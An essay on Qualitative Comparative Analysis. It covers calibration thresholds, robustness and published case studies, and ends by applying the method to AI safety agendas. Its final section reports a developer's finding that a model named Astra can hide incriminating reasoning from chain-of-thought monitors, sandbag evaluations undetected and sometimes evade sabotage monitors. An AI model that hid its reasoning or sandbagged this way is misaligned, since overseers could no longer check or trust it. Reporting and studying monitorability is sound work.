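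A programme's membership in a combination is its lowest score on any of the parts, and its membership in the absence of a condition is 1 minus its score. Consistency compares membership in the path, *x*, with membership in the outcome, *y*, for every case:

consistency = sum of the smaller of x and y ÷ sum of x

Fuzzy coverage has the same numerator but divides by the sum of *y*. If all the scores are 0 or 1, both formulas give the simple shares used for the crisp table.

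### Whether degrees help with a dozen programmes

Fuzzy scores preserve information that a crisp table loses, such as whether a programme only just counted as cheap or clearly did. The gain is smaller than it looks, because QCA sets most of this information aside when it builds the truth table.

Take a programme that scores 0.9 for an inside team, 0.6 for a metric, 0.7 for cheapness and 0.2 for outside demand. Its membership in row 1110 is the lowest of 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which is 0.6. Its membership in every other row is 0.4 or less. Unless a score is exactly 0.5, each programme has a membership above 0.5 in only one row, so twelve programmes can't fill more rows as fuzzy sets than as crisp ones. Rutten's central complaint about fuzzy QCA, in *Making degreeness count in QCA* (2025), is that the algorithm shortens the table by yes-or-no logic and doesn't use the degrees in that step.

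A fuzzy analysis also requires more decisions. With four conditions and an outcome, a crisp analysis needs five cut-offs and a fuzzy one needs fifteen anchors. A researcher who struggles to defend one threshold for "cheap" must now defend three. Schneider and Wagemann, who generally favour fuzzy sets, admit that the direct method can give a false impression of precision. For example, a score of 0.68 for a team of 30 is less exact than it looks because it comes from three judgements and a conventional curve.

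More seriously, a path can have high fuzzy consistency even when a programme contradicts it. The table below uses another invented set of twelve programmes, three on the path and nine off it.

| Programme | Path (x) | Outcome (y) | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on the path | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second on the path | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Third on the path | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Each of nine others | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

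The third programme is more on the path than off it, but it failed, so crisp consistency is 2/3, or 0.67, which is below the 0.75 threshold. Fuzzy consistency for the same three programmes is 2.1 ÷ 2.3 = 0.91. The full fuzzy calculation also includes the nine programmes off the path, which raise consistency to 3.9 ÷ 4.1 = 0.95, although they provide no evidence about what happens to programmes on the path.

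The scores differ because a failed programme on the path counts in full against a crisp score but only partly against a fuzzy one. Here it adds 0.6 to the denominator of the fuzzy score and 0.4 to the numerator, so it lowers the score only slightly. Rohlfing (2020), in *The choice between crisp and fuzzy sets in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, converted ten published fuzzy-set studies to crisp sets at each study's own crossovers and compared 267 truth-table rows. In 86 rows, consistency was above 0.75 with fuzzy sets and below it with crisp ones. The reverse happened in only four, although many QCA users had assumed that fuzzy sets provide the stricter test.

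Software for fuzzy QCA partially corrects for this with the "proportional reduction in inconsistency" (PRI), which discounts overlap that a case shares with both success and failure. In the example, PRI removes the contribution of the nine outsiders, but the result is still 0.88. A simpler safeguard is to list the programmes on each path with their outcomes. Anyone can do this for a dozen programmes in a few minutes, and the third programme would be easy to spot.

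Rohlfing sees nothing wrong with a researcher trying both crisp and fuzzy sets if the first type she uses shows no consistent pattern, provided she reports both results. He says she should conclude there is no pattern only if both fail. Reporting both is welcome, but a second attempt also makes it more likely that she will find a formula by chance.

Rutten proposes keeping the degrees as words. A researcher might describe a method as marginally, moderately, considerably or fully adopted, define each level, and then run a crisp analysis with the line drawn between two of them. For a dozen programmes this seems the better choice. It keeps a record of the close calls without inventing decimals, and it allows her to move the line and see what happens. (The chapter *Calibration*, in an online QCA manual, objects to using the term "calibration" for crisp sets, on the grounds that they involve only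 a simple recoding. The change to case 9 shows how much can depend on a simple recoding.)

### How fragile published results are

Specialists disagree about how often a small change of threshold matters in practice. Schneider and Wagemann think the danger is exaggerated. They argue that a concept usually leaves only a narrow range of plausible thresholds, and that results rarely change much within it. To illustrate this, they recalculated Emmenegger's scores with the direct method. Most countries kept the same score, and none crossed the 0.5 line. Sweden's score changed the most, falling from 0.33 to 0.09.

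Schneider and Wagemann kept the crossover inside the same gap, between 5.05 and 6.75, so their comparison shows only that the shape of the curve matters little when the crossover stays in that gap. They also say that the location of the crossover is crucial, and the dispute is about what happens when it moves past a case.

Krogslund, Choi and Poertner (2015), in *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground*, replicated three published political science articles while varying the anchors and the thresholds for frequency and consistency. They report that small changes gave strikingly different and often contradictory results. Skaaning (2011), in *Assessing the Robustness of Crisp-set and Fuzzy-set QCA Results*, had already pointed out the lack of such tests, and wrote that choosing these values introduces "some degree of arbitrariness" even when researchers try to justify them.

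Krogslund and colleagues also tested how well researchers can rank cases when the data contain errors. They drew random samples of 2 to 50 numbers, added noise, and counted how many pairs stayed in the correct order. Below about 20 to 25 cases, the results varied much more between samples. They conclude that researchers with few cases will be worse at finding the case that marks a boundary. The simulation doesn't quite establish this, because any percentage varies more in a small sample, and having only ten other programmes in a study doesn't make two programmes harder to compare. It does suggest that a study of twelve programmes depends more on luck, because one misplaced case is a twelfth of the evidence.

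Their example of a boundary problem is also open to challenge. They consider the mean and the median of national income as possible crossovers for "rich country", and find ten countries within 10 per cent of the mean and twelve within 10 per cent of the median. Schneider and Wagemann would reject both crossovers, but they would still have to draw the line somewhere, and a better reason for choosing a value doesn't remove the countries close to it on either side.

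Neither camp can say in general how often moving a threshold changes the result, because that depends on how many cases sit near a cut-off and how many other cases share their rows. Most of the invented programmes have a row to themselves, so when one crosses a cut-off, no other case in its row can offset the change.

### Moving one cut-off at a time

A researcher can measure how fragile her own table is with a protocol that Ioana-Elena Oana and Carsten Schneider proposed in 2021. Toyoda (2026) summarises its three parts in *ThS-QCA*. The researcher finds how far she can move each setting before the solution changes, then checks how consistency and coverage change and whether the paths still cover the same cases.

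To try this on the cheapness condition, suppose the researcher knows how much each method adds to the cost of running an AI system, and that she began by counting a method as cheap if it added less than 10 per cent. Case 10 adds 5 per cent, case 6 adds 9 per cent, case 9 adds 15 per cent and case 12 adds 20 per cent. The other cheap methods add less than 4 per cent, and the other expensive ones add more than 25 per cent.

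| "Cheap" means adding at most | Programmes that change | Parsimonious solution | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6 and 10 become expensive | `C + M*D` | 5/6 |
| 7% | 6 becomes expensive | `L*C + M*D` | 5/6 |
| 10% | none | `L*C + M*D` | 6/6 |
| 18% | 9 becomes cheap | `L*C + M*D` | 6/6 |
| 22% | 9 and 12 become cheap | `L*~M*C + M*D` | 5/6 |

The formula stays the same for any cut-off from 5 per cent up to, but not including, 20 per cent, so a slightly stricter or more generous cut-off than 10 per cent doesn't change it. Within that range, coverage drops once the cut-off falls below 9 per cent, because case 6 no longer belongs to its path.

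Thresholds outside the range distort the formulas in different ways. At 4 per cent, the only cheap programme that failed is reclassified as expensive, so low cost appears to be sufficient for success by itself. At 22 per cent, cases 1 and 12 fall in the same truth table row despite having different outcomes. The first path then includes only inside programmes without a metric, so a manager who took it literally would abandon her benchmark.

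### Moving all of them

The test above moves one cut-off while the others stay fixed. Toyoda's R package, ThSQCA, can move several together. It repeats the analysis for every combination of values and lists the resulting formulas. It moves only crisp cut-offs, although it accepts fuzzy scores for conditions that stay fixed.

Toyoda demonstrates how thresholds affect the solution using a sample data set with three conditions, setting the cut-off for each at either 6 or 7. The eight resulting tables produce five different formulas. When all three cut-offs are at 7, the solution is `X3 + X1*X2`, with a coverage of 0.88. Lowering only the cut-off for X3 to 6 removes X3 from the formula and reduces coverage to 0.30. The example shows that a one-point change can alter the solution, but the data are only for demonstration, so they can't show how often this happens in real studies.

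Toyoda argues that such changes can be findings, although most robustness tests treat them as a weakness. A higher threshold for the outcome may require a more demanding combination of conditions, so a researcher who tries several thresholds can learn which conditions each level of success requires. Rutten similarly suggests running separate analyses for different degrees of the outcome.

The invented table supports this argument when the outcome changes. All three outside programmes with a public metric at least had their results published. For the two that also had outside demand, a developer used their methods in a released model. Comparing the two formulas suggests that a metric gets an outsider's results published and that demand gets the method used. This hypothesis is useful, though case 9 is the only programme that separates the two levels.

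The argument works less well for the cut-off on cost. A researcher asking whether cheap methods get adopted has no separate interest in methods that add 7 per cent and methods that add 10. Both figures are attempts to define "cheap", and if they had given different formulas, she would not have known which to believe. Toyoda reserves the exploratory reading for thresholds that represent theoretically different levels. A researcher should decide which kind each threshold is before she sees the formulas, because it is tempting to call any awkward change a discovery.

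Three defensible values for each of five cut-offs produce 243 possible tables. Toyoda's software took about four seconds for sixteen tables, so 243 would take about a minute. That speed weakens one of Schneider and Wagemann's reassurances, that the effects of thresholds are too intricate for anyone to manipulate profitably. A fuzzy analysis with three values for each of fifteen anchors would have more than 14 million versions, although only the crossovers determine which row each programme belongs to.

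Printing 243 formulas would help nobody. A usable report could fit on a page or two:

- The values for each cut-off, with a reason for each, written down before the analysis.
- For each meaning of "adopted", the number of its 81 tables in which each path appears.
- The programmes whose scores change, and the changes that alter the formula.
- The formula at the values the researcher prefers, marked as her preference.

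A path that appears in 200 of the 243 tables is not therefore 82 per cent likely to be true, because all the tables describe the same twelve programmes. Many of the tables may also be identical, since moving a cut-off has no effect unless it crosses a programme's value. In the cost example, cut-offs of 11, 12 and 14 per cent all give the same table. A researcher who chose those three values would make her formula look robust without having tested it, so she should report how many of the tables differ.

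Krogslund and colleagues recommend first showing the results for all possible settings, and only then using knowledge of the cases to argue for particular ones. Rutten, by contrast, describes a good calibration in his handout as one that leads to a plausible explanation, and tells researchers to revise their calibration if the solution makes no sense. Revision is reasonable when a strange formula leads to the discovery of a mistake, such as a method scored as cheap by accident. But if a researcher publishes only one of her 243 tables, readers can't tell whether she corrected an error or picked the answer she liked.

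## What happened when research projects were compared this way

In 2015 the Climate and Development Knowledge Network (CDKN), a climate research funder financed by the British and Dutch governments, took on much the same task as the researcher in the invented example. It commissioned research meant to change policy in developing countries, and only some of its projects did so. *Shedding light on causal recipes for development research uptake* (Scholz, Kirbyshire and Simister, 2016) used crisp-set QCA to look for the combinations of conditions that led policymakers or practitioners to take up a project's findings within two years. The evaluation team had never used the method before.

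Other research funders have tried QCA. ACIAR (2022), Australia's agency for agricultural research in developing countries, applied it to a large set of past projects. The CDKN study covers only twenty, and its annexes contain enough detail for a reader to check much of the result.

### Twenty projects and thirteen conditions

CDKN had completed about fifty projects, and the team chose the twenty for which it had full information. Most dated from 2010 to 2012. CDKN later changed how it selected and managed projects, so the authors warn of selection bias. Ten of the twenty projects had uptake and ten did not.

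The conditions came from CDKN's theory of change, a written account of how a programme expects its work to produce results. The team scored each condition, and uptake, as 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1, and wrote a definition for every score. One researcher kept a file on each project explaining the scores, and at least one other checked them. The researchers agreed easily about a project's geographical scale but disagreed more often about how far policymakers had been involved. They settled those disagreements by discussion, drawing on the project manager's experience.

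The team then converted the scores to 1s and 0s. The counts below follow from the proportions in the annex.

| Condition | Ten projects with uptake | Ten without |
|---|---|---|
| Credible, good-quality research | 10 | 7 |
| Communication aimed at policymakers | 9 | 3 |
| Demand from policymakers | 8 | 2 |
| Engagement of stakeholders | 8 | 2 |
| Policy-relevant gap in knowledge | 8 | 5 |
| Influence on wider debate | 8 | 5 |
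| National or local scale | 6 | 4 |
| Earlier relationship with policymakers | 6 | 4 |
| Alignment with CDKN's work in design | 5 | 2 |
| Alignment with CDKN's work in implementation | 5 | 3 |
| Plans to continue the work | 5 | 5 |
| Receptive policy environment | 3 | 6 |
| Stable country | 3 | 7 |

The last two conditions were more common among the failures, and the team left them out. It ran QCA on the other eleven conditions, then on the eight that appeared in the resulting solution. It finally reported an intermediate solution based on six conditions, which has three paths, with consistency and coverage both equal to 1.

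| Path | Projects |
|---|---|
| `communication*influence*engagement*demand` | 8 |
| `implementation*~gap` | 1 |
| `gap*communication*~influence` | 1 |

### The Ahmedabad heat plan

One of the eight projects on the main path took place in Ahmedabad, a city in western India that had suffered a severe heat wave in 2010. The city government did not realise how many people the heat had killed until two research organisations, one American and one Indian, presented their estimates. It then joined the project as a partner, signed a formal agreement and appointed an officer to lead its part of the work.

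The researchers wrote briefing notes with recommendations for each vulnerable group and discussed their findings with officials as they worked. By the end of the project the partners had produced the city's Heat Action Plan for 2013, and the city had set aside $100,000 for the first measures. It has updated the plan each year since. Officials in at least four other cities expressed interest in doing something similar.

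The story fits the path well, but it includes causes that the path omits. Scholz and colleagues say that the researchers' aim of changing city policy was fundamental, and that the researchers' earlier contact with officials created the demand. The formula includes neither the policy-relevant gap nor an earlier relationship. An earlier relationship can easily drop out of the formula if it works by creating demand, because demand is then present in the same projects and separates successes from failures more cleanly. Scholz and colleagues list earlier relationships among the factors that surprisingly played no notable role, and rightly add that such factors may still have contributed to particular projects.

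### Rebuilding part of the data

The paper has no case-by-case table, so nobody can rerun the whole analysis with different thresholds. But the annex gives the conservative solution, in which one path covers four of the eight main projects, another covers seven, and three projects are on both. From this and the two paths that cover a single project each, readers can work out how all ten successful projects were coded on the six conditions.

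| Projects | Demand | Engagement | Influence | Communication | Gap | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four conditions on the path, which include demand, engagement and influence, occur together in all eight main successes, so the successes alone can't show which of the four mattered.

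The failures narrow down the explanation somewhat. The parsimonious solution offers two shorter terms for these eight projects, `demand*communication` and `demand*engagement*influence`. Each covers all eight and no failures, so either could be dropped. This model ambiguity matters to a funder because engaging stakeholders throughout a project takes a lot of time, and only one of the two terms includes it. The main text presents only the four-condition path, and the shorter terms are in the annex.

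The shorter term with two conditions allows a simple summary of all twenty projects.

| Demand from policymakers | Communication aimed at them | Projects | Taken up |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 8 | 8 |
| yes | no | 2 | 0 |
| no | yes | 4 | 1 |
| no | no | 6 | 1 |

This is probably the most useful result in the study, although the paper doesn't present it that way. A funder could understand it without Boolean algebra and check it against the next batch of projects.

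The two exceptions are the projects that were each the only one on their path. One studied coastal areas in four countries and reportedly informed climate policy in Ghana and Kenya. Its path includes the *absence* of a policy-relevant gap, and Scholz and colleagues suggest, on thin evidence, that this lack of policy focus may have helped it succeed. Seven other projects aligned closely with CDKN's work during implementation and did address a policy-relevant gap, and four succeeded. The coastal project may have been lucky, or it may have counted as a success only because the threshold for uptake was low.

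The other exception was a project that developed ways to fund climate measures in farming in Bangladesh, Honduras and Kenya. It communicated clearly and addressed a policy-relevant gap, but had no visible influence on wider debate. The paper suggests that a strong gap and good communication can make up for missing demand and engagement. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it rests on a single project.

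### Where the team drew its lines

Most conditions counted as present only at a score of 0.66 or 1, but uptake counted as present at 0.33 or higher. Under the written definition, a project scored 0.33 for uptake if a route to policy change still existed and people were doing work informed by the research, so a project could count as a success before any policy had changed.

The authors' reason for this is fair: they studied projects no more than two or three years after completion, and policy often takes longer to change. But "taken up" then covers both Ahmedabad's funded heat plan and a project that designed games to teach people about climate risk. Universities and aid organisations used the games, which is uptake of a kind, but the authors say the project led to little concrete policy change. A funder who wants to change laws would still need to know whether the main path holds at the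 stricter threshold, and nobody outside the team can check that without the individual scores.

After a first analysis, the team also raised the cut-offs for stakeholder engagement and for plans to continue the work, which it had decided were too low, so that only a score of 1 counted as present. The change to continuation plans didn't matter much because that condition appears in none of the final paths, but engagement is on the main path. The paper doesn't report the solution with the original engagement cut-off, so a reader can't tell whether the change corrected a mistake or improved the fit.

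The paper says the two conditions that the team dropped behaved "contrary to logic", since uptake was more common in unstable countries and in those with less receptive policy environments. The scores for these conditions came from international indices of fragility and political development, which may be a poor guide to whether a particular city or ministry wants advice on heat or farming. Chance is also a plausible explanation. If uptake were unrelated to stability, a gap as large as 3 against 7, in either direction, would arise about 18 per cent of the time.

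Either would be a good reason to distrust the two conditions. But the team wanted to test its assumptions about what helps research get used, and it removed the two conditions that most plainly contradicted those assumptions. The team would have done better to report one solution with the two conditions and one without.

### Conditions that already contain the outcome

Several definitions make it hard to separate a condition from uptake. A project got the top score for engagement if stakeholders took an active part and asked for its outputs after it ended, though it could also qualify if stakeholders had an active role as partners. People who ask for a project's outputs are already close to using them. The team made this overlap worse by raising the threshold for engagement to 1.

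Influence on debate has the same weakness. In Ahmedabad, the evidence of influence included press coverage of the heat plan and interest from other cities, but both came after the city adopted the plan. For the games project, the paper mentions a White House session under both influence and uptake. Scholz and colleagues say that alignment in implementation, the condition on the coastal project's path, is often shaped by a project's success in influencing policy.

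A path built from such conditions will have high consistency even if none of them causes anything. This gives a reader some reason, beyond the table itself, to prefer `demand*communication` to `demand*engagement*influence`. The team looked for evidence of demand mainly in project proposals and judged communication by the messages and the strategy for delivering them, so neither score requires anyone to have used the research. The separation isn't perfect, since a policymaker's active role in a project could count towards both demand and engagement, and nothing in the paper suggests that the people scoring the conditions didn't know the outcomes.

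### Whether credibility was necessary

The study's most prominent claim is that credibility is a "gatekeeper", necessary but not sufficient for uptake. All ten successful projects were credible, as were seven of the ten failures. Because seventeen of the twenty projects were credible, ten picked at random would all be credible about 10.5 per cent of the time. Only three projects lacked credibility, which is too few to show much about what happens to such projects.

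None of the solutions in the annex include credibility either. The team added it to all three paths in the main text because every successful case had it. Each path already had perfect consistency without it, so Baumgartner and Thiem would call it redundant.

The claim also depends on how the team measured credibility. A project counted as credible if it submitted its results to an international peer-reviewed journal without much help from CDKN, even if the journal didn't publish them. The coastal project submitted an article that apparently never appeared. If the team had required publication, that project would have been a success without credibility, and credibility would no longer have been a necessary condition. The team's more careful wording, that the findings "have not disconfirmed" their assumption, is about right.

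### How much of the fit could be luck

Eleven yes-or-no conditions give 2,048 possible combinations, and twenty projects can fill at most 1 per cent of them. If coin tosses had decided every condition, some formula would still have perfectly separated ten successes from ten failures about 95 per cent of the time. With six conditions the figure is about 21 per cent, but it applies only if the team chose the six in advance, and the team chose them because they had done well in earlier runs. Perfect consistency and coverage are therefore weak evidence for the solution as a whole.

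The main path is harder to attribute to luck. If someone had named eight projects beforehand, the chance that all eight would be among ten successes picked at random is about 1 in 2,800. The team didn't do this, but eleven conditions, each either present or absent, form only 220 pairs, so the chance that any pair would cover eight or more projects with no failures is below 8 per cent. That calculation ignores changes to thresholds and the conditions the team dropped. Still, luck is not the most likely explanation for demand and communication going together with uptake. Biased scoring is a more serious worry, and so is the possibility that CDKN's staff gave more help to projects that already looked promising.

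### What the study was for

Scholz and colleagues see QCA's main value as challenging or reaffirming assumptions. They treat their result as one piece of evidence among others, not as proof of a theory of research uptake. They found the software hard to use and the scoring expensive, and they recommend the method only to organisations that already collect most of the data it needs.

By that standard the study achieved something. It turned existing records into comparable descriptions of twenty projects, half of them failures, at a time when, as the authors note, development organisations were under pressure to report successes. Staff had to write down what they meant by "demand" and "engagement", and the definitions were published, so outsiders can now dispute those definitions. CDKN had assumed that planning for continuation and fitting a project to CDKN's own strategy both helped uptake,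 and the study gave it reasons to doubt that either did much.

The team didn't report the separate analysis of failure that Befani would have advised. It planned to add 15 to 20 projects a year as new impact reviews came in. That would have been a much better test than any further work on the original twenty, because the team had chosen the conditions without using the new projects.

### Learning from one analysis to the next

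The Polish study *The potential of consecutive qualitative comparative analysis as a systematic strategy* (Krupnik, Szczucka and colleagues, 2023) examined public subsidies for research and development in companies. It counted a subsidy as successful if the company earned income from the resulting product. The researchers ran three analyses, each designed to correct problems in the one before.

| Analysis | Companies | Consistency | Coverage | Main problem |
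|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.75 | 0.83 | measured income too early |
| 2 | 89 | 0.90 | 0.49 | paths hard to interpret |
| 3 | 34 | 0.96 | 1 | reused companies from analysis 2 |

(The notes to the paper's diagrams give 82 and 35 companies for the second and third analyses, not 89 and 34.)

The first analysis found that companies succeeded if they were larger than a microenterprise and had experience of launching new products. Earlier research had similarly found that subsidies tend to help companies that are already doing well. But the researchers then interviewed companies and learned that many products had not yet had time to earn anything, because the analysis covered projects that had *started* three years earlier. The formula also couldn't explain why some small, inexperienced companies had succeeded.

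For the second analysis, the researchers studied an older subsidy programme, whose projects had ended three years earlier. They reviewed 69 papers to choose better conditions and found seven paths, some of them for companies without an obvious advantage. Coverage was low partly because they took the sensible precaution of accepting only combinations with at least two companies. The harder problem was that administrative records couldn't explain the paths, such as why having a subcontractor seemed to matter.

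Krupnik and colleagues asked all the companies for interviews, and the third analysis covered the 34 that agreed. It began with thirteen conditions, as many as CDKN had started with. CDKN discarded conditions until six were left, but Krupnik and colleagues merged theirs into six broader ones. For example, they counted a company as having research experience only if it had experience of research projects, of bringing research results to market and of projects similar to the subsidised one. Befani's "same person" condition in the Bangladesh nutrition example merges conditions in the same way. Merging keeps more of the original information than dropping conditions would.

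The interviews explained the puzzle of the subcontractors. Companies with little research experience could succeed by cooperating formally with partners that had what they lacked, such as public research institutes. This finding is more useful to a funding agency than advice to support companies that are already strong, because the agency can help inexperienced companies find partners.

The rise in coverage from 0.49 to 1 is less impressive because the third analysis had far fewer companies, all of them volunteers. Its seven paths average fewer than five companies each, unless the paths overlap. The researchers acknowledge that many other models would also have fitted well. They used theory and interviews to help them choose among these models, and they had already analysed the same companies' results once. The sequence of analyses improved their measurements and questions but didn't test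 the final answer. They hope others will try the sequence on different subsidies.

### A small study that printed its table

Borradaile, Kretschmer and colleagues (2021), in *The Motivated Can Encrypt (Even with PGP)*, studied people instead of projects. Their outcome resembles the one in the invented table, since both concern who keeps using a method after learning about it. PGP encrypts email, and laboratory studies have repeatedly found it hard to use. The researchers surveyed political activists and others who had attended PGP workshops between 6 and 40 months earlier. Of 71 people invited, 26 replied and 19 were suitable for the analysis. Of those 19, ten still used PGP and nine had stopped.

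The study used five conditions: whether the person found PGP easy, had a personal reason to use it, wanted to protect a group, belonged to a community that used secure technology, and took part in high-risk activism. The nineteen people filled 12 of the 32 possible rows. One row was contradictory, with one person who had continued and one who had stopped. The parsimonious solution was

`easy*personal motivation + easy*~risk`

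It has perfect consistency and covers nine of the ten people who continued. The researchers had expected people at higher risk to be more likely to keep encrypting their email, but found the opposite. They kept the condition, reported the unexpected result and discussed possible reasons, such as activists planning their riskier actions face to face. CDKN's team could have treated its two awkward conditions the same way.

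The paper also includes the full truth table, so anyone can check the solution by hand. Checking it shows that the path `~personal motivation*~risk` would fit exactly as well as `easy*~risk`, which the paper doesn't mention. The choice between them depends on three people, who have randomly chosen words as pseudonyms in the paper.

| Name | Easy | Personal motivation | Group motivation | Secure community | High risk | Still uses PGP |
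|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olive | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Resale | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Resent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Resent found PGP harder than the other two did and had a personal motivation that they lacked. Either difference would distinguish Resent's case from theirs. It makes far more sense that Resent stopped because PGP was difficult than because of an extra reason to use it, so the published path is probably the better one. But the three were retired friends who had sought training together, so they hardly count as independent cases, and the only other person who supports this path is already covered by the other one.

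A tie in the solution for people who stopped using PGP has larger consequences. Borradaile and colleagues report that people stopped if they found PGP difficult and belonged to a community using secure technology, and they take this as confirmation that easier tools such as the messaging app Signal had replaced it. But "difficult, and wanted to protect a group" fits their truth table equally well, so the table isn't evidence for their explanation over the alternative. One participant did say that Signal had replaced email, which supports the researchers' explanation. Readers can check the tie in a few minutes because the researchers published their data.

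### University research

The impact case studies that Britain's national research assessment collects from universities are unsuitable for most uses of QCA, because they all describe successes and there are no failures to compare them with. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, describes them as five-page documents that set out an impact outside academia and the research behind it. RAND's *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies* used other methods, including text searches and close reading, and concluded that the routes from research to impact are "complex, diverse and unique".

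Rossi and Sengupta (2022) used a more promising design in *Implementing strategic changes in universities' knowledge exchange profiles*, a study of twelve British universities. They asked how managers change the way their universities work with businesses, public bodies and other outsiders. They identified the changes from a national dataset covering most UK universities, then used interviews and published strategy documents to find out what managers had done. Unlike in the CDKN study, the outcome and the conditions came from different sources, so a manager's enthusiasm in an interview couldn't affect whether the university counted as a success.

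Universities that broadened their outside work had encouraged all their staff to look for opportunities, while those that specialised had set limits and targets for staff engaged in particular activities. Rossi and Sengupta had expected this contrast from management theory, but they also found a third group, which switched from some activities to others and used a mixture of measures. The study covered twelve universities, an average of four for each kind of change. Its outcome was the direction of change, so it shows how universities became more specialised but not whether they benefited from it.

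## Whether alignment agendas can supply the data

Nobody appears to have published a QCA of alignment agendas or AI safety organisations. CDKN could compare its twenty projects because it had commissioned all of them and kept files on both failures and successes. Alignment research has no such archive, so a researcher would have to build the data table from papers, blog posts, inventories of the field and the documents developers publish with their models.

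The closest published studies apply QCA to other questions about AI. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) reports three paths that lead students to intend to hide their use of AI, with a consistency of 0.81 and a coverage of 0.52. It sets every crossover at the median, a practice that Rutten rejects. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024) compare thirty countries in *Evaluating the Impact of AI Research on Industry Productivity*. The QCA guidelines by Weitzel, Gerow and Thatcher include a worked example on "alignment" in the sense of the fit between a firm's computer systems and its business strategy.

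*AegisShield* (2025), the closest study in size, uses QCA on fifteen case studies to evaluate a tool that identifies cyber threats. When a case study left out a detail, the researchers inferred it. For example, they classed a system that stored hospital patient data as healthcare. That inference is fairly safe, but nobody could infer in the same way whether a developer had tried an alignment method and dropped it.

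### Agendas, organisations and methods

The newest broad inventory of agendas is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* by the consultancy Arb Research. It covers about 70 agendas over the year to 30 November 2025. A typical entry gives the agenda's aim, some of the people working on it, its funders, a rough estimate of staff numbers, published criticisms and recent outputs. Arb calls the review shallow because its team spent about two hours on each entry.

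Arb defines an agenda as "an abstraction spanning multiple papers and organisations in a messy many-to-many relation", which makes some agendas very hard to score. One example is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning an AI model writes before it answers or acts, to catch signs of misbehaviour. Arb names Leo Gao of OpenAI and Rohin Shah and Erik Jenner of Google DeepMind among those working on it, along with researchers outside the developers, such as Owain Evans. Condition L in the invented table, a team inside a frontier developer, would therefore be both true and false of this agenda.

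Organisations have the opposite problem. Anthropic's researchers appear under several agendas, including lie detection and sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. If Anthropic used one of these methods but not another in a released model, the company as a whole would be neither a success nor a failure. Arb also doubts that anyone can treat OpenAI as a single agent, and quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he rarely gets to have anybody work on anything.

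A single method is a better unit than an agenda. "Inoculation prompting", for example, means prompting a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't pick up a broader habit of misbehaving. A developer either used this when training a given model or did not, and the first paper on it has authors with known employers. "Iterative alignment", by contrast, is Arb's name for the everyday work of adjusting models by looking at their outputs. It is too broad to be one case, since Arb estimates that it occupies more than 500 full-time staff and calls it leaderless.

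A researcher who uses methods as cases could be tempted to split one successful agenda into five successful methods and leave a failed agenda whole. The paths would then seem to rest on more cases than they do. The researcher therefore needs to set a rule for what counts as one method and apply it before looking at the outcomes.

### What would count as success

The outcome that matters most is lower risk from AI, and QCA can't use it. Arb describes AI safety as work intended to prevent *future* systems from having large unintended effects, so the outcome can't be observed yet. Waiting wouldn't solve the problem, because all the methods share one world. They would all score 1 if no disaster happens and 0 if one does, which leaves no difference in outcomes to compare.

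Test results are available sooner, but each kind of method has its own tests. Researchers judge a monitor by the misbehaviour it catches, and a method for removing dangerous knowledge by what the model can no longer do. Scoring both on one scale of success would require arbitrary decisions.

Publications and citations are the easiest outcome to count. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,780 AI safety papers and released their data. They used titles and abstracts and left out blog posts, which usually lack the necessary records, although they note that new safety research often appears there first. Such a dataset measures attention by showing what researchers write about. Arb lists 44 outputs for sparse coding in one year, more than for most agendas. Its list of criticisms includes *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and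 Deprioritising SAE Research* (SAEs, or sparse autoencoders, are the main tool of sparse coding). If citations were the measure of success, papers citing those negative results would count in the agenda's favour.

Adoption by a developer is the best available outcome, and the invented table uses it. Evidence of adoption comes mainly from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model and what safeguards they applied. But developers decide what to include. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists reasons why a company might keep safety research to itself, including commercial advantage, national security and the effort of writing a paper. A company could leave a method out of a system card for the same reasons.

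If a system card doesn't mention a method, the entry should be "unknown", not 0. McLean (2024) follows a similar rule in *Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports his interviews with seventeen experts. When seven of them held a view, he warns readers not to conclude that the other ten rejected it, since not every topic came up in every interview. A crisp truth table has no place for an unknown, so the researcher has to ask the developer, leave the method out, or run the analysis once with each value.

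### A method that spread as it became less reliable

Even a well-documented adoption doesn't show that a method works, as OpenAI's use of chain-of-thought monitoring illustrates. Before it released its GPT-6 Astra model, the company promised "additional chain-of-thought monitoring", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that the company now monitors for misalignment whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. This takes significant computing power and parallels OpenAI's internal system, which monitors everything the model does, including its chains of thought. On any reasonable threshold, chain-of-thought monitoring gets a 1 for adoption.

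In the same document, OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*.

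The monitoring may still be useful, since these results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade it. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but the drop is hard to interpret because monitorability is also falling, and a model that hides its reasoning better might receive fewer flags too.

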